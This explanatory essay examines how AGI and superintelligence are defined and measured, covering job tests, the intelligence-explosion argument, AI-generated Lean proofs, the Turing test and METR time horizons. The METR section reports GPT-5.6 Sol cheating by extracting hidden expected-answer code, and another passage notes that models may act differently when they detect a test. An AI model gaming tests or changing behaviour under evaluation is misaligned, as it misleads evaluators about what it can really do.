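A job is more than a list of separate tasks. Suppose a project has 20 steps and an AI does each correctly 95% of the time. If each step depends on the one before and nobody corrects mistakes, the AI will complete the project correctly only about 36% of the time. A person with the same error rate may do much better by noticing that an earlier figure looks wrong and fixing it. Mazeika and colleagues found that many failures occurred because the AI couldn't check its own work, especially when checking meant watching a video or trying out a game.

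Doing a job also involves working out what the task is. An accountant may be told only that the March figures look odd, and must find out which figures, who produced them and what the manager is worried about. GDPval's instructions normally include such details. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to an average of 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. None of the three tests lets the AI talk to a client, and GDPval leaves out work that depends on unwritten knowledge or on communicating with other people.

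Averages can also hide serious mistakes. Experts judged about 3% of GPT-5's losing entries in GDPval to be catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. At that rate, an employee who did one such task each working day could make four or five catastrophic mistakes a year, and few employers would keep that person. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but an employer would need to know how many.

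Mollick's experiments with Fable 5.2 are more recent, but they are one person's uncontrolled trials. He asked it to start a business that would earn $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time each month. It considered 22 ideas, chose a newsletter about upcoming park and water projects for equipment sellers, and read public agendas from 201 local governments to write the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had done this. But he stopped before finding out whether the model could run the business, and he suspected it would need a few hours of human help a week.

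Brand and Burnham therefore expect AI systems that score highly on these tests to change jobs more than eliminate them. Workers would spend less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking, as many programmers already do.

An AI could make a job unnecessary without being able to do every part of it. A new technology often changes the whole process instead of copying what people did, as the computer scientist Ernest Davis argues in the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1*. Video streaming, for example, put rental shops out of business without automating tasks such as reshelving cassettes. The employment test may therefore underestimate the economic effect of an AI that fails it.

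### The argument that AGI is not a milestone

In *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no level of AI ability will suddenly transform the economy. A company's announcement that it has built AGI, by whatever definition, therefore gives businesses and governments no reason to act. They also suggest that if AGI were so momentous, it should be obvious when someone has built it.

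Their main reason is that inventions affect the economy slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from the products built on it, their early adoption and the later changes people make to use them well. Factories could buy electric motors in the 1880s, for example, but many owners replaced one large steam engine with one large motor and gained little. The big gains came mostly in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their factories around many small motors. On this view, a hospital with an excellent AI would still have to connect it to patient records, retrain its staff and settle who is responsible for errors.

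If this is right, a definition based on economic effects can be applied only after those effects appear. Somebody in 1890 could not have seen the effects of electricity in that year's output. Patwardhan and colleagues similarly call adoption and growth figures "lagging indicators", which is why they test what AI can do instead. The charter's definition also concerns what systems can do, so in principle one could apply it before anybody buys them. But the existing tests cover only self-contained pieces of work, and the surest way to find out whether an AI can do a whole job is for many employers to try it. Even a definition based on ability therefore depends partly on adoption, which takes time.

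A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, objects that Narayanan himself has described a foreseeable future in which chief executives could leave most of their big decisions to AI. AI capable of this would be AGI or close to it. Both sides may therefore expect similar machines and disagree mainly about how quickly those machines will change the world.

The more important reply is that some risks can arise before AI is widely adopted. Atomic bombs destroyed two cities in 1945, eleven years before the first full-scale nuclear power station opened. An AI that could help someone design a dangerous virus or break into a bank's computers could do great harm before it had any visible effect on productivity. The attacker needs only one working copy and doesn't have to wait for hospitals or banks to reorganise. Developers can also use a new system in their own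 research before selling it. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* predicts that AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress within the next few years.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that ability is different from power. A system can do only as much damage as its access to money, networks and equipment allows, so people can limit the danger by limiting the access. This is a good reason for restrictions, but whoever chooses them has to know what the system can do before granting it access, and economic statistics would arrive too late to help.

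OpenAI's charter has the same difficulty with timing. The company promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. It suggested that a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The company would have to act before AGI arrived, so it could not keep the promise using a definition that can be confirmed only afterwards.

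AGI is a poor warning sign for specific dangers. An AI might become dangerous at hacking long before it could do most people's jobs, or it might do most office work without being able to help anyone make a biological virus. People worried about a particular danger would do better to test for the ability that creates it than to wait for a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

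## What superintelligence means

Definitions of superintelligence differ over which people a machine must surpass, at which tasks and by how much.

Irving John Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". By this definition, the machine must beat the best individual in each activity, including the best mathematician at mathematics and the best poet at poetry.

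In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom defined the term as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The word "virtually" allows a few exceptions, which any sensible definition needs. A careful adult never loses at noughts and crosses, for example, so no machine can far surpass that adult at the game. This makes Good's definition, which allows no exceptions, impossible to meet if read literally.

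Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) expected AI to surpass "biological humanity as a whole", which is much harder than surpassing any individual. A company with thousands of engineers can design a modern airliner, for example, but no individual can. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), which calls for a ban, refers to AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "All humans" could mean each person separately or everyone together.

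Some people also include a prediction in their definition of superintelligence. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the actor Stephen Fry said that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. But the statement he was supporting calls for a ban only until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably. That condition would make no sense if superintelligence were uncontrollable by definition.

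Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues divided the path to superintelligence into stages in *AI 2027*, a scenario they published in April 2025:

- A superhuman coder does the programming in AI research as well as a leading company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply.
- A superhuman AI researcher does the same for all the mental work in AI research.
- A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better at this work than the best human researcher.
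- An artificial superintelligence is much better than the best person at every cognitive task.

Their later forecasting model defines the last stage more precisely. The gap between the AI and the best people must be twice the gap between the best people and a typical professional.

Companies tend to use the word more loosely. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders applied it to systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI" and thought that AI might exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta promised everyone a "personal superintelligence" that would help them reach their goals and be better friends, without specifying whom it must outperform. In June 2025 Microsoft presented a diagnostic system as a step towards "medical superintelligence". The system solved 85.5% of a set of difficult published cases, while doctors who had to work without colleagues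 or reference books solved 20%. Under Microsoft's usage, a superintelligence need not be general, so a chess engine would count as one in chess.

| Definition | Compared with | Domains | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | The best person at each activity | All intellectual activities | Far better |
| Muehlhauser and Salamon | All humanity together | Not specified | Far better |
| Bostrom | People, without saying which | Virtually all | Much better |
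| OpenAI, 2023 | An expert in each field | Most | Not specified |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | All humans, separately or together | Essentially all | Significantly better |
| *AI 2027*, superintelligent AI researcher | The best human researcher | AI research | Vastly better |
| *AI 2027*, artificial superintelligence | The best person at each task | All cognitive tasks | Much better |
| Meta | Nobody in particular | The user's own goals | Not specified |

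### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom described three possible forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but roughly a hundred or more times faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter. This last form is the hardest to define, and writers usually explain it by comparing people with animals. A chimpanzee with a thousand years to spare would not work out calculus, so people must have some advantage over chimpanzees besides speed.

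Suppose an AI matches a typical expert in every field, but not the best one, and runs a hundred times faster than a person. It would get through a year's thinking in less than four days. Bostrom would call this a speed superintelligence. Whether it meets Good's definition depends on whether finishing sooner counts as surpassing someone. The AI would beat the best people at a great many tasks if the deadline were a week, but it might not if there were no deadline, because a typical physicist who thought for a century might never come up with general relativity.

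Now suppose the company runs a million copies of the AI at human speed. They work 168 hours a week instead of 40, so they put in as many hours as 4.2 million full-time experts. UNESCO counted about 8.9 million full-time researchers worldwide in 2018, so even this workforce would probably not surpass humanity as a whole.

The copies would also tend to make the same mistakes. If a million experts each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will almost always be right, but if a million equally accurate copies all make identical errors, the majority will be right only 70% of the time. Real copies would fall in between, since their instructions and random choices would differ. They would do best on work that divides easily, such as translating every book in a library, and worst on work where each step depends on the one before.

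A large scientific institution can do things that no individual can. Thousands of physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, found the Higgs boson in 2012. Bostrom doesn't count such institutions as superintelligent because a collective superintelligence has to outperform every existing system, including them. But his definition of speed superintelligence has no such condition. The fast AI would therefore count, even though it does only about as many hours of work as 420 full-time experts and so CERN could outperform it at many tasks.

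| Case | Better than each person (Good, or one reading of the statement) | Bostrom | Better than humanity together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | No, only one domain | No, only one domain | No |
| Expert-level AI, 100 times faster | Only if speed counts | Yes | No |
| A million copies of it | Only if numbers make up for talent | Yes, if they cooperate well enough | Probably not |
| Large scientific institution | No, not a machine | No, part of the existing standard | No |

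*AI 2027*'s final stage gives much the same answers as Good's definition. Meta's phrase is too vague to settle any of these cases.

### Good's argument for rapid self-improvement

Good thought that the first ultraintelligent machine would lead to an "intelligence explosion". His argument has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
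3. The machine can therefore design better machines than any person can.
4. It can design a machine better than itself, which can design a still better one, and so on.
5. Machine intelligence therefore quickly leaves human intelligence far behind.

The third step follows from the first two, but it compares the machine only with individual people. Large teams build modern AI systems, so a machine better than any single designer could still be worse at design than the team that built it. The argument is stronger if the machine, or a group of its copies, can outperform the whole team.

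The fourth step assumes that a better design exists and that finding the next improvement doesn't become too hard. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better by some agreed measure, the next improvement is 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. The total improvement will never exceed about 21%, however many generations follow. If instead every generation is 10% better than the last, performance doubles about every seven generations. Good gave no reason to expect steady improvements rather than shrinking ones.

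The fifth step also requires the generations to come quickly. If developing a new system takes eight months of thinking and two months of waiting for training runs and experiments, even infinitely fast thinking would only cut the total from ten months to two. A clever machine could find ways to shorten the experiments or design better chips, but manufacturing the chips would still take time.

Good wrote that designers would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both. Developers have since made a great deal of progress without much of that understanding, by training large networks on huge amounts of data. His argument doesn't depend on that understanding, because it applies to any design method that a more capable machine could improve. He also claimed that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how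 to keep it under control.

I. J. Good's argument gives strong reason to think that progress could speed up once machines do most AI research. But he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and his argument doesn't support that certainty. How fast and how far the process would go depends on facts about research that the argument leaves out.

### Why AGI need not come first

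The process leading to superintelligence could start before AGI exists, although people usually assume that AGI will come first. Muehlhauser and Salamon, for instance, describe human-level AI leading fairly quickly to systems far beyond humanity. But after its first step, Good's argument relies only on the machine's ability to design better machines. A system that was excellent at AI research could start the same process even if it was useless at law, medicine or comforting a child. The stages in *AI 2027* allow for this, since the first three concern only programming and research.

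A system that did AI research well couldn't be very narrow, because the work involves mathematics, programming, choosing experiments, interpreting unexpected results and keeping track of a project for months. It might meet some of the looser definitions of AGI. But skill at AI research might not help much with abilities such as negotiation, where good training data are scarce and practice takes time. In that case, the system could become extremely good at research and remain ordinary at much else.

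Whether AGI or superintelligence arrives first also depends on the definitions. An AI that outperforms the best people at every cognitive task is also AGI by nearly any definition, so superintelligence in this sense can't come first. But the two could arrive almost together. Suppose an AI far surpasses the best people at nineteen out of twenty abilities but has a worse long-term memory than an ordinary adult. If AGI requires human-level performance on every ability, this system becomes AGI only once its developers fix its memory, and by then it is already far better than people at the other nineteen. Under Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires surpassing people in only "virtually all" domains, it might have been a superintelligence before it was AGI.

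### Measuring beyond the human range

A score that ranks a system against people can show that it is better than everyone, but not how much better. Two systems that outperform every person on a test both get the top rank, even if one is far better than the other. IQ scores stop being meaningful even before that point, because the samples used to calibrate them include so few people at the top.

Games avoid this problem because the players can compete directly. Chess ratings are based on results, so they can be used to apply the numerical margin that Kokotajlo and colleagues later proposed. If a typical grandmaster is rated 2,500 and the best player 2,850, the gap is 350 points. An AI would need to be twice that gap, or 700 points, above the best player, which means a rating of 3,550. The best player should then score fewer than two points in 100 games against it. The best engines are rated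 around 3,600, although these ratings come mostly from games against other engines.

Nobody can do the same calculation for writing a constitution or running a hospital. These activities have no winner and no agreed unit, so "twice the gap" has no exact meaning. One could compare time or cost instead, but neither is a good measure of quality. For example, one system might take a tenth of the time another needs to produce an equally good engineering design.

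How long a problem has gone unsolved is also a poor guide. That depends on how many people tried to solve it and what methods they had, and the problem may be nearly solved by the time a machine gets to it. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians felt they were closing in on the Navier-Stokes problem when OpenAI announced that its AI had solved it.

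### Answers that people can and cannot check

People can sometimes check an answer they couldn't have found. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 is 193,707,721 multiplied by 761,838,257,287. He reportedly spent three years of Sundays finding the factors, but anyone who can do long multiplication can confirm them in an hour. People can therefore tell if a machine surpasses them at a task like this.

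Research proofs used to be much harder to check because an expert had to follow every step. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) acknowledged that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, can do much of this work. A person or an AI writes the theorem and its proof as code, and the software rejects any step that doesn't follow from earlier ones. People then mainly need to check that the code states the theorem they care about.

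On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down, with its speed rising to infinity. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claimed that it could. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reported that an unreleased model took about 88 hours to find the proof, and that turning it into Lean code and checking it took another 17. The work involved 10,000 AI agents, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), so it might be better evidence of what many agents can do together than of what any single system can do.

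The result concerns a fluid with an outside force acting on it. The official problem, set by the Clay Mathematics Institute, allows this version. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* quotes OpenAI as saying that the result settled two of the official statements. In November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic claimed that a flow can also break down without an outside force. Their proof depends on a numerical certificate that they have not yet released, and Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* found no report that anyone outside the team had confirmed their result.

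OpenAI's Lean code passed the check, and the mathematicians who spoke to NPR in September believed the proof was technically correct. But they had learned little from its 166 pages. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper "is not written for humans".

The code also differed from the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) illustrate the problem with a school-level example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The statement is true, but their proof used the wrong factors, (x − 1)(x + 1)². When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model replaced it with a correct one, based on (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted the code, which confirmed the theorem, but the original proof was still wrong.

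In the Navier-Stokes work, Bastounis and colleagues found that one estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean code requires five. The code therefore proves a weaker estimate by a different route. They claim only that Lean hasn't verified the paper's argument, not that the paper is wrong. Anders Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. It is therefore reasonable to believe the theorem, but to wait for experts to check the written proof before trusting it.

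OpenAI's next release was harder to assess. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that the company published the manuscripts, covering 372 groups of results, on 6 October and withdrew three the next day. A sign error had invalidated one argument and affected two related papers. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof by late November. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the work to be correct or fixable, but expected some of the proofs without Lean code to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

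The successes alone don't show how capable the model is. OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each group of results answers one problem, the success rate is about 9%. This would still be remarkable if experts had failed to solve any of the problems, but outsiders can't judge how hard they were without the full list. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model couldn't solve.

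The largest proof so far is of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, which Alpöge proved with Anthropic's Claude. His Lean code, released on 20 November, runs to 17 million lines. A person reading one line a second for forty hours a week would need more than two years to finish it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day after its release. Volunteers confirmed that the code compiles and that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already examined. They also ran the proof through several independent checkers, in case one had a fault.

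The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Its prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Alpöge himself admits that he doesn't fully understand the proof. Similarly, a committee of five physicists accepted OpenAI's proof of part of another Clay problem, on the Yang-Mills theory of particle physics, on 10 November. The committee vouched for the Lean code but did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

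Lean can therefore establish that a machine has proved something no person had, even when nobody can follow the proof. It can't measure whether the machine chose an important question or found an illuminating explanation, which mathematicians also value. Many other fields have nothing like Lean. Doctors can test a drug that an AI proposes, but a trial may take years and may miss rare side effects.

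For some decisions, even the outcome doesn't make clear how good the advice was. A finance minister who follows an AI's advice during a currency crisis can't rerun the crisis with advice from the best economists. If the economy recovers, the AI's advice may have been brilliant, ordinary or slightly harmful. A long record of such decisions might show that the AI was better than the economists, but the minister would have to rely on the AI many times to build that record.

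## Why tests may not show that AGI or superintelligence has arrived

Even if everyone agreed on a definition of AGI, they would still need evidence that a system met it, and tests could mislead them. A system may pass a test without having the ability the testers care about, or have the ability and fail. The oldest example of such a test is the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation.

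### The Turing test

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the test in close to its original form. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. The judges were University of California San Diego students and paid online participants. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular human character, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. A perfect imitation would score about 50%, so judges found the model more convincing than the real people. Meta's LLaMa-3.1, with the same instructions, scored 56%. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, models could also pass in 15-minute conversations.

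Few people took this as proof of AGI. Few judges had tried to test the systems' reasoning, and Benjamin Bergen said the models won by making humanlike mistakes, not by showing how much they knew. He thinks the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". The results for the weaker systems support him. ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s, passed for human 23% of the time, and GPT-4o 21%. GPT-4o is far more capable than ELIZA, so a good test of intelligence would have separated them easily.

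In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth said that the Turing test is "a test of human gullibility rather than machine intelligence". He added that the test's standard keeps changing because what it takes to convince people changes.

### Moving the goalposts

For decades many people treated the Turing test as a serious standard, so dropping it just after a machine has passed looks suspicious. People tend to stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it, a habit called the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is credited with a well-known version, that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Reading printed text, for example, was once a research problem in AI and is now a routine feature of office scanners.

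People can drop a test because they have learned that it measured less than they thought. It was once reasonable to guess that a machine able to beat the world chess champion would be good at planning in general, but Deep Blue could only play chess.

If a system passes a test but can't do the other things people expected a passing system to do, the test was a poor guide to those abilities, and there is good reason to replace it. If the system can do them and critics still won't accept the result, they are moving the goalposts. Critics are more believable if they named the missing abilities before the system passed, and if ordinary people have those abilities.

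By this criterion, people were mostly right to stop relying on the Turing test. They had expected a machine that could talk like a person to be able to do much of what a person can do with words and a computer. Yet months after GPT-4.5's success, the best AI systems still failed at nearly all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. By the same criterion, sceptics who cite those projects as evidence that AGI has not arrived should either accept a high score on them later as evidence that it has, or explain now what else would be missing.

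### Construct validity

A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures what it is said to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They split each benchmark into the phenomenon it should measure, the task and the scoring method. In GSM8K, for instance, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and the scoring method is to check whether the model's answer exactly matches the correct one.

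A high score can be misleading if the questions don't represent the ability being tested well. Some mathematics contests ban calculators, so their questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model that does well on them may still struggle with larger numbers. A low score can also be misleading, because a model may solve a problem but lose the mark for not following a benchmark's strict answer format.

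Bean and colleagues found that 78% of the articles defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and only 53% came with any evidence of construct validity. These percentages are approximate, because two experts reading the same article agreed only moderately. The review also stops at 2024. Still, the experts would have to be very wrong for most of these benchmarks to be well-founded measures of general abilities.

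One way to check what a benchmark measures is to compare it with others. Scores on a reasoning test should correlate strongly with scores on other reasoning tests, and less strongly with scores on tests of other skills, such as reading. Language models' scores on most tests rise together, so the weaker correlation is hard to show, and a supposed reasoning test may instead measure reading.

### Contamination and saturation

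A benchmark is contaminated if its questions, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. The model may then remember answers instead of working them out. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI checked GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, by writing about 1,200 new problems of the same kind and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models did about equally well on both sets, so contamination didn't explain their high scores.

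Saturation causes the opposite error. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it can no longer separate them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. A successor could be far better at mathematics and gain at most two percentage points.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that the problem isn't confined to the top of the scale. Each extra degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature, but an extra point on a benchmark can mean a large improvement in ability or hardly any. If a benchmark consisted of major scientific discoveries, rising from 0% to 1% could matter more than rising from 50% to 90%. Benchmark scores can usually rank systems, but they are a poor measure of how much better one system is than another. This makes superintelligence especially hard to recognise, since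 most definitions require a machine to be *far* better than people.

### Under-elicitation

In Jones and Bergen's experiment, GPT-4.5 passed for human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a character, but only 36% of the time without that instruction. Testers who hadn't given it a character would have concluded that it couldn't pass the Turing test. Failing to bring out an ability that a system has is called under-elicitation.

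The score on a fair test is therefore a lower bound on what a system can do. Better instructions or a better harness may raise it, as with GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3. A larger budget may also raise it by allowing more attempts. If a system solves a problem on 30% of its attempts, it has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, and that success is usable if someone can recognise a correct answer.

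Whether AI outperforms people at a task can depend on the budget. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reported that people had spent about $2,500 for each 1% improvement, though METR considers that figure very uncertain. The best models gave more improvement per dollar than people did on small budgets, but on budgets above about $3,300, people gave more than any of the models.

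Anyone who claims that "the system" has reached human level needs to specify the model version, its instructions, harness and tools, the time and computing power it may use, how many attempts it gets, and how much help people may give it. Bergen said that the models could appear human but perhaps couldn't work out how to do so themselves, so a person had to tell them. Someone who requires AGI to be autonomous could reasonably refuse to count the 73% result.

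Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are in a test.

### METR's time horizon

These problems combine in METR's best-known measure, a model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would take. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizons of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

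METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The curve can be written as:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

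A model with a two-hour horizon can do about half of the METR tasks that take a person two hours, but this doesn't mean that it can do half of all work that takes that long. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic marking. The human times come from people who are new to the project, and an employee who knew the code might be much quicker. METR expects horizons for different kinds of paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

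To estimate a model's horizon well, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours, but with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, according to Timothy Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). David Rein of METR wrote that the measurement really is "extremely noisy." Only five of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

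In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol added a different difficulty. It cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden method. On one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated its time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
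|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The lowest figure is about a day and a half of work, and the highest is nearly seven weeks. Counting cheating as failure suits an employer who wants the work done as instructed, but it may underestimate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have managed without it. Counting cheating as success gives Sol credit for software it never wrote, although finding the shortcuts also took skill. Leaving out those attempts avoids both errors but removes all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

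METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded from other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. This was sensible, but anyone who uses the trend to fill gaps in the evidence is assuming that progress has continued as before, and so would be slow to notice a system that had suddenly jumped ahead.

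### Later measurements

METR has since tried harder tasks. In September 2026, it tested Claude Opus 5.5 on only five, with an emphasis on long and difficult work (METR, 2026). Strong models are more likely to fail tasks like these, but five are too few to estimate a general ability precisely.

METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

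Tests like these avoid some of the old weaknesses, but they are expensive and their results can be hard to judge. One attempt at a 200-hour task takes a person five weeks of full-time work and would cost $30,000 at $150 an hour. METR is therefore likely to rely more on estimates of how long people would take. Open-ended work also needs human judges, who may not recognise work much better than their own.

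The human times are already a weak point, because METR treats each one as exact although it may come from only a few people. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for this in a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves changed much more. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a plausible systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too high or too low.

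The difference makes sense, because a ruler whose marks are all too close together by the same proportion will give the wrong height for a child but the right percentage growth each year. The post is one person's analysis, and it couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could affect the doubling time too. A threshold for AGI depends on how good AI is, and if the post is right, METR's chart is weaker evidence of that than of how fast AI is improving.

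Measurements of real work give a lower figure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They completed 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. These figures imply a 50% horizon of roughly two hours, compared with METR's estimate of 12 hours for a model released eight months earlier. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it greatly overstate the length of research task that AI can do in practice.

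Both figures could be right, because they describe different tasks. Real research comes with vaguer instructions and more background to absorb than METR's self-contained problems. Even at OpenAI, the agents' success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for some kinds of programming, so no single time horizon describes the agents well. OpenAI's figures also come from internal estimates. Still, Naam's objection matters for any definition of AGI based on work.

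Better access to a company doesn't necessarily settle such questions. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to staff, internal data and results from unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported METR's warning that the index behind this estimate may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't easily form their own view.

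### Arrival without a date

If AI improves in many small steps, even good tests may not reveal when it became AGI. For example, the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 166 for GPT-6 Astra. These scores don't mark a boundary between one kind of system and another.

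Suppose people agreed to call a system AGI once it scored 165. If each score could be wrong by three points in either direction, any of the three models might have been the first to reach that threshold. Which model qualified would also depend on the subject. Astra scores 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167. The arrival of AGI would be much easier to date if scores suddenly rose by 30 points.

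The first system to reach AGI or superintelligence might also be one that the public can't use. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the recent acceleration at Anthropic is clear only if one includes the company's unreleased models. Or a better harness might bring an old model to that level without any new model being released.

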